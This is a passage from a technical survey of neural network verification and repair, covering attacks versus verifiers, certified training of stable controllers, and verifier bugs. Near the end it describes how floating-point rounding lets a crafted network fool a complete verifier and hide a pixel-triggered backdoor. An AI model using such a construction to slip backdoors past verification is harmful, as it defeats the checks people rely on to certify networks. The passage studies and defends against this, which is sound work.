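PGD generally found no counterexamples on the ACAS Xu networks, although all 34 violated property 2. Boetius and colleagues therefore report no PGD results for them. A repair loop that used only PGD would have stopped immediately on most of these networks and returned them unchanged.

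A plot by Bauer-Marquart and colleagues shows a whole region of violations in one slice of a network's input space, so the violations are not isolated points. SpecAttack minimised the same satisfaction function as PGD and did find counterexamples, so the problem must lie in how PGD searches. Ten random starts are few, but at least one would usually succeed if many starting points led to a violation. For all ten to fail more than half the time, fewer than about 7% of starting points can lead to one.

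A likely reason is the size of the input set. A robustness box around a digit lets each pixel change by only 0.03, and in a box that small, the slope at one point often predicts how the network behaves in the rest of the box. Property 2 lets both angles take any value and the distance vary widely, so the network's output can rise and fall many times across the box. A local search then easily ends in a local minimum that is not a violation.

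SpecAttack had the opposite weakness. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which is tolerable for the five inputs of ACAS Xu but not for the 784 pixels of a digit image. On the digits, it was no faster than the early-exit verifier and tended to find smaller violations. Testing either attack on only one of these problems would give a misleading impression of its strength.

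### One bad repair behind a good median

One ACAS Xu network was a large exception to the median accuracies in the table. After repair with SpecAttack, it agreed with the original network on only 14.5% of the grid, compared with 99.5% after repair with the early-exit verifier alone. The average change in its scores was about the same in both cases, 0.16 and 0.17. This can happen if two scores are almost tied over much of the input space, because a tiny change can then reverse their order and change the advisory.

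The median for ACAS Xu covers only cases in which every source succeeded, so it excludes this network, on which the optimal verifier timed out. SpecRepair's 2021 results include the same figure of 14.5% for this network, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one run. Both repaired networks passed the final verification because property 2 does not cover ordinary performance. A repair loop therefore needs to test ordinary performance separately.

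### Correcting listed counterexamples without searching again

Chi and colleagues tested repair methods that correct a fixed list of counterexamples without searching for new ones. For each of 35 ACAS Xu networks, they gave several methods 500 counterexamples to property 2, then tested the repaired network on 5,000 others. PRDNN and REASSURE corrected all 500 in every network. On the new counterexamples, PRDNN was right 97.3% of the time on average and REASSURE 92.2%, though REASSURE's rate on one network was only 49.2%. Chi and colleagues' own method, PatchPro, is a later version of the patch-based repair described earlier. It trains on a verifier's bounds for the whole input set, and it corrected all 5,000 new counterexamples.

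The result for image classifiers was more extreme. On a convolutional digit classifier, PRDNN corrected every adversarial image it received, up to 1,000, with one image per neighbourhood. AutoAttack then found a new adversarial image in every one of those neighbourhoods. But these methods change the network only once, and a loop that searched again after each change would probably have done better.

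PatchPro also shows the opposite problem, where an attack finds nothing but no proof is available. For larger classifiers of colour photographs, it applies the verifier only to the last layers, over ranges of internal values that Chi and colleagues estimate from attacks. The ranges may miss some values, so they claim no proof for these repairs. AutoAttack failed on every test image that the original network had classified correctly, and accuracy under attack equalled ordinary accuracy (93.4% for one network and 88.3% for another).

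These figures should be treated with caution because PatchPro chooses its patches using an image that a classifier in use would not have. For an image outside the repaired neighbourhoods, it selects patches by the original network's prediction on the unaltered image and keeps them for every altered version, whereas a classifier in use would receive only the altered image. Chi and colleagues suggest detecting altered images with a separate method, but the reliability of the defence then depends on that method too.

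### Later comparisons

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* comes closest to counting how often a verifier rejects controllers that a search has passed, though its search randomly samples complete runs instead of using an adversarial attack. Three of its controllers had no failures in sampled runs that started in the region the verifier had to cover. The verifier accepted one unchanged and rejected the other two. One of the rejected controllers steers a simulated car and had completed 1,000 sampled runs safely. The repair changed its action in 39 small regions of the state space and took 42 seconds, including the new proof.

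The sampled runs almost never visited some of those regions. Those regions may contain rare failures that sampling missed, or the verifier's bounds may have been too loose. Without a concrete failing run, the rejections count as "unknown" in the terms used here, so they do not show that sampling was wrong in either case.

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) keeps the verifier fixed and varies the source of counterexamples, much as the 2023 study did. On a pendulum problem, training took an average of 1,563 iterations to reach a verified result when an enumeration method identified whole unsafe regions, and 1,934 with random samples. The spread was 111 iterations with enumeration and 506 with random sampling. Because the averages differ by less than the spread for random sampling, this one problem is weak evidence that enumeration makes training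 faster, but better evidence that it makes training time more predictable.

Like Charon, α,β-CROWN can attack before it attempts a proof. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the usual sequence for control problems: PGD on a large batch of starting points, then one pass of bound propagation, then, if the question is still open, branch and bound starting from those bounds. A retraining loop that calls such a verifier already attacks first, so a separate attack is useful only if it finds violations that the built-in one misses, or larger ones that make retraining more effective.

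## Neural controllers: attacks, verifiers and certified bounds compared

Researchers who train neural networks to control machines have retrained them on counterexamples for years. They first got the counterexamples from solvers that can prove that no violation exists, then switched to PGD during training to save time. Some now train mainly on a verifier's bounds. Several groups used the same simulated machines, so their methods are easier to compare than most repair methods.

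### Stability as a claim about every state

A controller reads the state of a machine, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and chooses an action, such as a torque. It is stable if it brings the machine to a goal state, for example with the pendulum balanced upright, and keeps it there. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which it does this. Simulation cannot prove which states are in this region, because each run covers one starting state for a limited time.

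A Lyapunov function lets us prove that a machine will approach its goal by checking single steps instead of following its motion forever. It is a function V of the state that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, like a measure of the energy left in the machine. If V shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at every step, it approaches zero, so the machine approaches the goal.

As in the earlier specifications, there is a set of allowed inputs, here all the states in a region, and a requirement, here that V decreases from each of these states to the next. A counterexample is a state from which V does not decrease. The controller and V are often both neural networks, which the loop trains together. V is used only in the proof, so a counterexample shows that this V fails to prove the controller stable, but another V might succeed.

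A single state where V does not fall can break the argument that a system reaches its goal. *PolarNet* (Zhong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs a system whose state is one number x, with its goal at 0 and V(x) = x² + sin²(πx). When the controller's output is zero, V falls at every x between 0 and 1 except at about 0.56 and 0.90, where the system stands still. From any start between 0.56 and 1, the system moves to 0.90 and never reaches the goal. Random samples almost surely miss both points. Even a sample exactly on one of them would add nothing to the usual training loss, which penalises only increases in V. Many methods therefore require V to fall by some minimum amount, so states close to the two points also count as violations.

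V can also fall everywhere in a box without the box being a region of attraction. Take a state with two numbers and these rules for the next step:

```
next x1 = 0.5 x1 + 5 x2
next x2 = 0.5 x2
V = x1² + 100 x2²
```

V shrinks by at least 34% at every step. But from the state (0, 1), the system moves to (5, 0.5), far outside the box in which both numbers lie between -1 and 1. A proof that covers only that box doesn't apply to what happens next. The usual remedy is to claim only a level set, which contains the states with V below some number ρ. If the proof covers the whole level set, V never rises there, so a system that starts in the set can't leave it. In this example, the largest level set that fits in the box has ρ = 1 and fills about 8% of it.

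### Solvers inside the training loop

In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) trained a network for the Lyapunov function V together with a controller, which was almost always linear. After each round of training, the solver dReal searched the whole region for a state that violated the Lyapunov conditions, and they added any state it returned to the training data. They call the solver a "falsifier", which is a verifier in the sense used here. Because of dReal's tolerance, some returned states did not actually violate the conditions, but this could not make the final proof wrong.

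In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) replaced dReal with mixed-integer programming and made the controller a neural network too. Their solver finds the worst violation and collects other counterexamples during the search. It handles only piecewise linear functions, so they first trained another network to approximate each machine's dynamics.

They compared two ways of using the solver's results. One trains the network on a growing list of the counterexamples it finds, as in the repair loops of earlier sections. The other changes the weights in the direction that reduces the current worst violation, without keeping a list.

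| Machine | Numbers in the state | Growing list | Worst violation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 seconds | 224 seconds |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 948 seconds | 1,005 seconds |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | unfinished after 5 days | 65.7 hours |

A 2D quadrotor is a drone that moves only in a vertical plane. Its average for the growing list excludes two runs that timed out. Dai and colleagues suspect that the list fails on the largest problem, the 3D quadrotor, because the network overfits to a few counterexamples, which can represent a two-dimensional state space but not a twelve-dimensional one. Training then removes the listed violations and creates others elsewhere, as when the dip moved from 0.7 to 0.71 in the running example. Dai and colleagues ran the 3D quadrotor only three times and call the comparison inconclusive.

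These times are for small regions. For larger ones, the pendulum took up to three hours and the 2D quadrotor a day. The certificates also apply only to the approximate dynamics, which were noticeably inaccurate for the 3D quadrotor. When Dai and colleagues simulated the 3D quadrotor with the original equations, V sometimes rose, although the quadrotor always reached its goal.

### PGD during training

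Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, removed the solver from the training loop. They also changed the requirement:

```
for every x in the box:
    V(x) >= ρ,  or
    V(next x) <= (1 - κ) V(x)  and  next x is in the box
```

Here κ is the fraction by which V has to shrink. The rule requires nothing of a state with V(x) ≥ ρ, because that state lies outside the claimed region. Chang, Dai and their colleagues required V to fall everywhere in the box, then claimed the largest level set that fits inside. The new rule lets the edges of the box cut off part of the claimed region, as long as no step leaves the box. In the two-number example, ρ can then rise from 1 to 2, and the region grows from 8% to 13% of the box.

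The change was essential for the 2D quadrotor. Under the old requirement, PGD found violations throughout training, so no verifier could have verified the result.

The training loop uses PGD for two purposes:

```
repeat
    use PGD to find the lowest V on the boundary of the box
    set ρ to γ times this value
    use PGD to find states in the box that violate the requirement
    add these states to the training data
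    train the controller and V on all the data
```

With γ above 1, the region can extend to the edges of the box. The first term of the training loss adds up the violations at the collected states. A second term pulls selected states into the region, because training could otherwise satisfy the requirement by making the region tiny. A third penalises large weights, which makes the networks easier to verify. Training starts with a small box and enlarges it step by step.

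After training, α,β-CROWN checks the requirement. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* explains that the verifier treats the controller, the physics and V as one computation, and bounds the change in V as it would bound the output of a single network. Unlike a mixed-integer solver, the verifier can bound functions such as sines directly, so it doesn't need another network to approximate the physics.

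Verification took 33 seconds for a pendulum, 39 seconds for a vehicle that follows a path, and 1.1 hours for the 2D quadrotor. Yang and colleagues also verified controllers with output feedback, which receive only sensor readings instead of the full state. The quadrotor measures distances with a lidar, and an additional network estimates the state from these distances. The proof has to cover every combination of true state and estimation error, so a simplified quadrotor with four state variables requires a proof over eight variables. Verification with output feedback took 94 seconds for the pendulum and 8.9 hours for the quadrotor.

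The quadrotor controllers have only two hidden layers of eight neurons each, so most of the difficulty comes from the number of dimensions and the size of the region.

### The final check decides the size of the region

Yang and colleagues conclude that PGD's counterexamples are sufficient for training and that verification "only needs to run once post-training". "Once" refers to a whole stage with many verifier calls, and this stage works differently from the final stage in the repair experiments by Boetius and colleagues. The conclusion therefore does not necessarily contradict those experiments, in which the verifier often found further violations after the attack had stopped finding any.

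The stage begins with an estimate of ρ from training. If the verifier accepts it, the algorithm multiplies ρ by a constant until a check fails. If the verifier rejects it, the algorithm divides ρ until a check succeeds. It then uses bisection, repeatedly testing the midpoint between the largest accepted and smallest rejected values until the two are close enough.

In the two-number example, suppose training gives a candidate ρ of 1.5 and the constant is 2. The verifier accepts 1.5, rejects 3 and 2.25, accepts 1.875, rejects 2.0625 and accepts 1.96875. With a tolerance of 0.1, the search stops there, having certified the region with V below about 1.97 in six calls, three of which failed. All six calls checked the same weights, so the last accepted call is a valid final verification.

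(As printed, the algorithm returns the last value it tested, whether or not the verifier accepted it. With a tolerance of 0.2, it would stop one call earlier and return 2.0625, which failed. The certificate belongs to the largest accepted value.)

A repair loop keeps the specification fixed and retrains the network when the verifier finds a violation. Here a violation only shrinks the claimed region. If PGD missed a violation near the edge of the region used in training, the bisection excludes that edge and still ends with a certificate. The success of the final stage therefore shows that PGD can train a controller with some provable region, but not that PGD removed every violation from the target region.

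If the verifier runs out of time at some value of ρ, the algorithm treats the "unknown" result as a violation and tries a smaller value, so the certified region may be smaller than the region where the requirement actually holds. The bisection finds no valid ρ if V does not decrease at some states arbitrarily close to the goal. In that case, only more training can help.

A certificate of stability is of little use without the size of its region, since any region can be shrunk until it passes. Based on the volume that Shi and colleagues measured, the verified region for the quadrotor with output feedback fills about 0.0007% of the box. This is less tiny than it sounds because the box has eight dimensions, and a smaller box with 23% of its width in each dimension would have the same volume as the verified region.

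Failed verifier calls can also take a long time, and an attack can replace some of them. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026), PGD tests each candidate region first. If PGD finds a counterexample, the bisection rejects the candidate without calling the verifier, α,β-CROWN, but it accepts a candidate only if the verifier certifies it.

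### Why some networks are hard to verify

Two networks can give identical outputs and still differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. Consider this network, for x from 0 to 1:

```
0.5 + w relu(x - 0.5) - w relu(x - 0.5)
```

The two terms cancel, so the output is 0.5 whatever w is. But a verifier that encloses each ReLU between straight lines treats the terms separately, and its best lower bound on the output is 0.5 - w/4. This bound is -24.5 when w = 100, but it is zero or more when w is at most 2, and the verifier can then prove at once that the output is never negative.

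No input violates the requirement, so there is no reason to expect training on counterexamples to reduce w. Here the verifier can still prove the requirement by splitting the input range at 0.5, but a deeper network with a high-dimensional input region may need millions of splits. This helps explain why Yang and colleagues needed minutes to train their quadrotor controllers but hours to verify them. The PGD-trained image classifiers in the comparison by Melis and colleagues were similarly hard to verify.

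Yang and colleagues' penalty on large weights would also reduce w, but it acts on all weights alike, including those the controller needs. A penalty on the verifier's bound acts only on weights whose change can improve that bound.

### Training on certified bounds

Shi and colleagues follow this approach in CT-BaB ("certified training with branch-and-bound"). They train on pieces of the box instead of single states. For each piece, linear bound propagation gives a lower bound on the satisfaction function, and training raises that bound.

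Shi and colleagues write their loss in terms of the violation. In terms of the satisfaction function, it is

```
average over all pieces of
    max(0, ε - bound) + λ max(0, ε - attack)
plus a term that keeps the region large
```

"Bound" is the certified lower bound for the piece, and "attack" is the lowest value that PGD finds in it. The margin ε is 0.0001. A piece is proved for the current weights when its bound reaches zero.

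PGD thus remains part of the training, but with a weight λ of only 0.0001. The value it finds can never be lower than the certified bound, so a piece that satisfies the bound term also satisfies the PGD term. Shi and colleagues keep the PGD term because it quickly removes most real counterexamples, and the bounds can then handle what remains.

A bound over the whole box would be far too loose to train on, so CT-BaB starts by dividing the box into a grid of tens of thousands of pieces. After each pass through the data, it halves every piece whose bound is still negative, along whichever dimension gives the two halves the lowest total loss. Difficult parts of the box therefore end up with more and smaller pieces than easy parts. For the 2D quadrotor with full state information, the number of pieces grew from 46,336 to about 29 million. Because the weights keep changing, a piece that was once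 proved can later fail and need another cut.

The region term penalises the network if the share of random states inside the claimed region falls below a target. Without it, training could make V large almost everywhere, and the claim would be easy to prove but would cover almost no states. Shi and colleagues fix ρ at 1 from the start, so the final check applies to a region that training has already shaped. If that check fails, they suggest more training, as in an ordinary repair loop.

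The final check is still necessary, and it can be most of the work even when training has proved a high share of the pieces. Between 94.0% and 99.9993% of the pieces were proved by the end of training, depending on the machine, and α,β-CROWN had to split the rest further. The share was highest for a pendulum, for which the verifier needed only 12 more pieces. It was lowest for the quadrotor with output feedback, where the unproved 6% came to about 1.2 million pieces. To finish that proof, the verifier went through 2.7 billion smaller pieces, more than 2,000 for each unproved one.

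### Times and regions compared

Shi and colleagues compared CT-BaB with the PGD loop by Yang and colleagues on five tasks, and ran the PGD loop's published code to get its training times.

| Task | PGD loop: training | PGD loop: verification | CT-BaB: training | CT-BaB: verification | Growth of certified region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 8.4 min | 33 s | 1.7 min | 1.8 s | 2.1 times |
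| Path tracking | 12.4 min | 39 s | 3.3 min | 3.0 s | 1.1 times |
| Pendulum, output feedback | 7.3 min | 94 s | 11.8 min | 5.3 s | 2.0 times |
| 2D quadrotor | 8.1 min | 1.1 h | 1.5 h | 49 s | 16 times |
| 2D quadrotor, output feedback | 7.5 min | 8.9 h | 2.0 h | 0.8 h | 164 times |

The last column compares volumes, which makes the improvement look larger than it is in any one direction. A region with 164 times the volume in eight dimensions is about 1.9 times as wide in each dimension, and a region with 16 times the volume in six dimensions is about 1.6 times as wide. Even after this growth, the region for the quadrotor with output feedback fills only about 0.1% of its box.

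CT-BaB moves work from verification to training. On the 2D quadrotor with full state information, training took eleven times as long as with the PGD loop, and the total time rose from 1.24 hours to 1.51. PGD would therefore have been faster for someone who needed only one controller and could accept the smaller region. With output feedback, CT-BaB cut the total from 9.0 hours to 2.8. Fast verification also saves more time when the final check has to run several times, as in a bisection.

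The verification times for CT-BaB also benefit from a change to the verifier. α,β-CROWN normally starts with the whole box and chooses its own splits, but Shi and colleagues made it start with the pieces that training had split the box into. The proof is still sound because the verifier computes new bounds for every piece with the final weights, as in IVAN, which reuses the splits of an old proof.

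Without these pieces, verification took 144 seconds for the 2D quadrotor. That is still much less than 1.1 hours, so most of that gain comes from the networks themselves. With output feedback, the method depended on reusing the pieces, because without them the verifier had not finished after 12 hours. The PGD-trained controller needed 8.9 hours, though for a much smaller region.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of training on bounds, because the two methods also encourage large regions in different ways and CT-BaB trained the 2D quadrotor over a box that allowed twice the range of tilt angles. Still, the CT-BaB controller has a larger certified region and a shorter final check in all five tasks. Nobody has yet shown the same for machines with many more dimensions, which Shi and colleagues list as a limitation. Splitting the input box becomes harder with every dimension.

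### PGD with dReal, and the states next to the goal

Some researchers still use solvers instead of certified bounds. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, August 2026) combines PGD with dReal, the solver that Chang and colleagues used. Its method is the attack-first loop from the repair experiments, with a fixed specification. When dReal reports a possible violation, the method samples states around it and adds only the real counterexamples to the training data.

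They adapt the attack to the places where dReal has trouble. In their experiments, 30% of the starting points lie close to the excluded area around the goal, where proofs tend to fail. On one task, they run a particle swarm alongside PGD. The swarm moves many candidate states according to the best values found so far. It needs no gradients, which can vanish in networks with tanh neurons.

The method produced verified controllers for three simulated systems: a chaotic system, a magnetically levitated ball and a pendulum. Each system's state has only two or three variables, compared with up to eight for α,β-CROWN. Hu and colleagues estimate each system's initially unknown equations from measurements, assuming they know which mathematical terms can occur in them. For the pendulum, the measurements contained errors of limited size, and the proof covers every model that fits the measurements within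 that limit.

All these methods must treat states near the goal separately, because V and its change both approach zero there and even a small error in a bound leaves their signs uncertain. Chang and colleagues exclude a tiny ball around the goal and regard deviations inside it as physically insignificant. An example in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* instead requires V to shrink by 10% at each step, with a tolerance of 0.000001. If the system also stays in the box, this proves that V eventually falls to about 0.00001, but not that it reaches zero.

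Hu and colleagues try to close this gap with a separate proof for the ball around the goal. The system behaves almost linearly near the goal, and standard theory can prove a linear system stable. The proof extends to the whole ball if its radius is below a threshold, which depends on how strongly the system curves away from its linear approximation. For the chaotic system, the radius was 0.1 and the threshold was 0.83. For the levitated ball, they were 0.04 and 0.062.

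But the threshold requires the largest curvature anywhere in the ball, and Hu and colleagues use the largest value among sampled points, so this part of the argument depends on a falsifier. The threshold is inversely proportional to the curvature estimate, so the argument for the levitated ball fails if the true value is more than about 54% higher than the estimate. The argument for the chaotic system would still hold if the true value were eight times the estimate. A sound upper bound on the curvature, for example from interval arithmetic, would make the argument a proof.

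## Errors inside the verifier: bugs and rounding

A proof that a verification algorithm is sound assumes that the algorithm works on the right network and specification, uses a valid bound for every layer, and computes without rounding. An implementation can break any of these assumptions. It may then report "verified" for a property that does not hold, even though the proof is correct.

A retraining loop catches a false "violated" result by running the network on the returned input, as it should for every candidate counterexample. A false "verified" result comes with no input to test, so the loop stops with the network certified for a requirement it violates.

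A bug or rounding error in the verifier is more likely to make it accept a violating network during a retraining loop than in a single check. If a bug makes the verifier accept one in a hundred violating networks, and the errors are independent, a loop that would otherwise check 30 violating networks before finding a good one stops too early with probability 1 - 0.99^30, or about 0.26. The risk may be greater for methods that train on the verifier's own bounds, such as CT-BaB, because training could lower the loss by moving the weights to values for which the verifier computes the bounds wrongly.

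### A region with gaps

Yang and colleagues found a serious bug in the code of *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Clark and colleagues, 2023). One task in that paper was to stabilise a simulated aircraft with six state variables. The Lyapunov conditions had to hold wherever the largest absolute value among the six was between 0.1 and 1, a region shaped like a box with a small hole around the goal. To cut out the hole, the code used the smallest absolute value instead of the largest, so it skipped every state in which at least one variable was within 0.1 of its goal value. It should have skipped a millionth of the box, but it skipped 47% (1 - 0.9^6).

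Yang and colleagues could reproduce the published results with the faulty code, but training for this aircraft no longer succeeded with a corrected version from December 2023. This suggests that the skipped states were the hard part of the problem, though it does not prove that the original controller violated the conditions in them. Because the bug was in the description of the region, even a perfect solver would have missed any violation in those states.

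### Networks with hidden counterexamples

To test a verifier for false "verified" answers, developers need networks with known violations. Violations that are easy to find don't test the proof, because most verifiers run an attack first and skip the proof if the attack succeeds. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained the networks in *SoundnessBench* to have violations that attacks miss.

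For each of ten inputs per network, they chose a random point near the edge of the allowed box and a wrong class for it. One part of the training loss trains the network to put this point in the wrong class, but only until that class leads by 0.01, because a larger lead made the point easier to find. The other part, adversarial training, removes all violations that PGD can find. It uses the attacked inputs from the last 300 passes through the data, because training only on the newest ones often made the network fail again on earlier ones. A retraining loop keeps its list of old counterexamples for the same reason.

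Zhou and colleagues then discarded every planted counterexample that AutoAttack or a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps could find. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. In two networks, the counterexamples were on average 0.00026 and 0.00073 from the nearest correctly classified input, in boxes with radii of 0.5 and 0.2, so they lie just across the decision boundary.

Every "verified" on one of these problems is false. The counts below follow from the percentages that Zhou and colleagues report:

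| Verifier | False "verified" answers | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Tanh neurons, transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | None |
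| PyRAT | 0 | None |

An average pooling layer replaces each small patch of an image with its mean. The bound propagation library auto_LiRPA treated the step from one patch to the next as always equal to the patch width. When the two differed, it computed wrong bounds without a warning. Both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use this library, so checking one against the other could have missed the error. The library's developers fixed the bug using the test cases. Nobody has established the cause of Marabou's errors, though its developers suspect the connection to the solver Gurobi.

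PyRAT gave no false answers, but it also found none of the hidden counterexamples. It left all of these problems undecided, so giving no false answers is only weak evidence that it is sound.

Marabou had also given false answers on transformers earlier, in the 2023 competition, when it "verified" an entire benchmark of vision transformers. No other tool found a counterexample, and the error came to light only later. In 2026, ACT "verified" all 200 instances of the transformer benchmark, which raises the suspicion that its answers are false too. ACT did not enter that year's hidden-counterexample benchmark, which could have provided some evidence of whether its answers are reliable.

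### Wrong answers in the competition

The yearly competition awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time. However, a negative total on one benchmark counts as zero, so it doesn't reduce the points a tool earns on others. In 2026, NeuralSAT gave 963 right and 86 wrong answers on a benchmark of small text classifiers and scored zero there. These errors, and eight more on the hidden-counterexample benchmark, lowered its overall score by about 140 points, and it finished fourth, 88 points behind PyRAT.

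Ladner and colleagues report counts for the 2026 main track that add up to 1,135 wrong answers. The counts combine false "verified" answers with "violated" answers that lack a valid counterexample, so the number of false "verified" answers is unknown. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955 of the wrong answers. It received no credit for a counterexample on any benchmark, so most of its errors were probably unsupported "violated" answers, which are less harmful than false "verified" ones. NeuralSAT had 94 errors, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN 1 each. The other five tools had none.

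Even a separate count of false "verified" answers would give only a minimum for how many there are. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can reject a "verified" answer only if another tool supplies a valid counterexample. Otherwise, a false "verified" answer earns full points.

The count also depends on the numerical tolerance. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues discovered that some counterexamples violated the specification on one computer but not on another, because the two rounded differently. They therefore scored the competition twice, once without a tolerance and once with a tolerance of 0.000001 for counterexamples:

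| Tool | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, with tolerance | Accepted "verified" answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 382 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Each tool lost as many accepted "verified" answers as it gained wrong ones, so the tolerance turned 433 "verified" answers from right to wrong. SobolBox only samples, so many of its 382 may be real mistakes. But a tolerance can also make a correct proof count as an error. With a factor of 500, for example, f just meets its requirement, but x = 0.7 would pass as a counterexample under the tolerance, and a verifier that had proved the requirement would lose 150 points. Because of this problem, the 2026 rule described earlier doesn't let a counterexample that needs the tolerance count against a proof.

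### Tolerances in the solver

Rounding can make a verifier's answer wrong even if its code has no bugs. Solvers for mixed-integer programs are also designed to accept small errors. By default, Gurobi accepts a solution that violates a constraint by up to 0.000001, or in which an integer variable is up to 0.00001 away from a whole number.

In the encoding of the repaired network r, a switch value of 0.00001 therefore counts as "off" but still lets the first neuron output up to 0.301 × 0.00001. Multiplied by the output weight of -400, this gives an error of about -0.0012. The error is harmless for r, whose lowest output is 0.1, but it could make the verifier wrongly report "violated" for a network whose lowest output is exactly 0.

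Loosened constraints like this one allow outputs that the network cannot produce, so they tend to cause errors that a loop can catch. Rounding in the solver's intermediate results can either allow impossible outputs or rule out possible ones. Repaired networks that only just meet their requirement are particularly vulnerable to rounding errors. Training to a small positive margin, as described earlier, helps only while these errors are small.

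### A network that defeats a complete verifier

Rounding errors can be as large as an attacker wants. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a network that contains a switch:

```
B(x) = 1 for x from 0 to 0.5, then falls to 0
C(x) = relu(ω B(x) - ω + 1)
```

Here ω is a very large number. For x up to 0.5, C is ω - ω + 1 = 1, and the network chooses one class. For almost all larger x, the sum is far below zero, so C is 0 and the network chooses the other class.

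As in the earlier example with 2^24, the order of the additions matters. If ω is 1,000 and the computer keeps three significant digits, 1000 - 1000 + 1 gives 1, but 1000 + 1 - 1000 gives 0. The network adds the 1 last and so computes the right value, but a solver rearranges sums and may add the 1 earlier. The switch then seems to be off for every x, so the verifier reports that the class never changes.

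With 64-bit numbers, the same thing can happen once ω exceeds 2^53. Zombori and colleagues tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, with three solvers (Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK). They checked whether the class stays the same for all x from 0 to 1, using 500 slopes for B and 17 values of ω. The class always changes somewhere in that range, but MIPVerify found no violation in any of the 8,500 combinations with any solver.

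An inspector would notice a weight of ω = 2^54, but the attacker can replace it with smaller weights in successive layers that multiply to the same value. With 20 layers, each weight needs to be only about 6.5, and with 50 layers about 2.1. For ω = 2^54, between 92% and 99% of these disguised networks still fooled MIPVerify with all three solvers, and for larger ω, all of them did.

Zombori and colleagues also used the switch to add a backdoor to a classifier of handwritten digits. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network raises its answer by one, so a 3 becomes a 4. The pixel is black in every image in the data set, so ordinary tests never trigger the backdoor. When each pixel may change by up to 0.1, an attacker can make the network misclassify every image. MIPVerify reported that an attacker could do this for only 4.38% of the images, the same figure as for the network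 without the backdoor.

Their defence multiplies every weight by a random factor very close to 1, so the two large terms no longer cancel. If ω is 10^17 and the factors vary by a billionth, the terms differ by up to about 10^8, and the added 1 no longer matters. In about half of cases, the difference is negative and the backdoor stays off permanently. In the other half, the backdoor still works but the verifier can detect it. When the factors varied by a billionth, MIPVerify detected a working backdoor on 98.3% of the images. Since the factors change the weights, the altered network is the one that should be certified and deployed.

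Ordinary retraining is unlikely to produce weights that cancel this precisely, so the attack matters most when the weights come from someone else. Switching to bound propagation isn't enough to prevent it. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) reports that attackers who can change the weights or the architecture can also exploit rounding in CROWN, the bound propagation method on which α,β-CROWN builds. Zombori and colleagues' preliminary tests suggested that several other verifiers were vulnerable too. A verifier is protected if it makes a valid allowance for its own rounding errors.

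### Rounding outwards

An interval stays valid if the program always rounds its lower end down and its upper end up. With three significant digits, 1000 + 1 becomes the interval from 1000 to 1010. Subtracting 1000 leaves the interval from 0 to 10, which contains the true value of 1. The verifier can't rule out that the switch is on, so the worst result is "unknown".

Allowing for rounding loosens the bounds, because every operation can widen the interval. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested the verifier ERAN, which also allows for rounding in the network itself. In 32-bit arithmetic, its GPU version certified almost nothing on four of five image classifiers. Even after Murray reduced the rounding allowance below what soundness requires, ERAN lost most of its certificates on three of the five.

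Guarding against rounding errors does not always hurt performance so much. PyRAT's developers say that their tool maintains floating-point soundness, and it came third in the 2026 competition without a wrong answer. But outward rounding protects only against rounding errors. It would not have corrected the pooling bounds or the region with gaps, and users must still trust the rest of the code.

### Proofs for an independent checker

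A verifier can also write down a proof of its answer, which a much simpler program then checks. In r, for example, suppose the first two neurons are on and the third is off. In this case x is at least 0.7, and the output is

```
r(x) = 400 x - 279.9
```

Multiplying x ≥ 0.7 by 400 gives 400x ≥ 280, so the output is at least 0.1. The number 400 is the whole proof for this case. A checker only has to multiply and add, which it can do with exact fractions, without knowing how the verifier found the number. If rounding had changed 400 to 399.9999, the same steps would still prove an output of at least 0.0999. The verifier can therefore use fast floating-point arithmetic without anyone having to trust its calculations.

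A complete proof lists the splits and gives such multipliers for each case that remains after splitting. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, can produce these proofs. Researchers have written a checker for them in the theorem prover Imandra so that they can also prove properties of the checker.

Users still have to trust the checker and the translation of the network and its specification into constraints. A checker that does its own translation can expose an error like the one in the pooling bounds, but may repeat the error if it relies on the verifier's translation instead.

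Proofs can also become very long. The final check of the quadrotor with output feedback went through 2.7 billion pieces, and a proof would need an entry for each. Zhou and colleagues add that proof production works only with particular verifiers, so it cannot test the others. The competition does not yet require proofs, but Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a long-term goal.

### A certifier proved correct

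Researchers can prove once that the program itself is correct instead of checking each answer. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) did this in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* for a certifier of local robustness that measures changes to the input by Euclidean distance.

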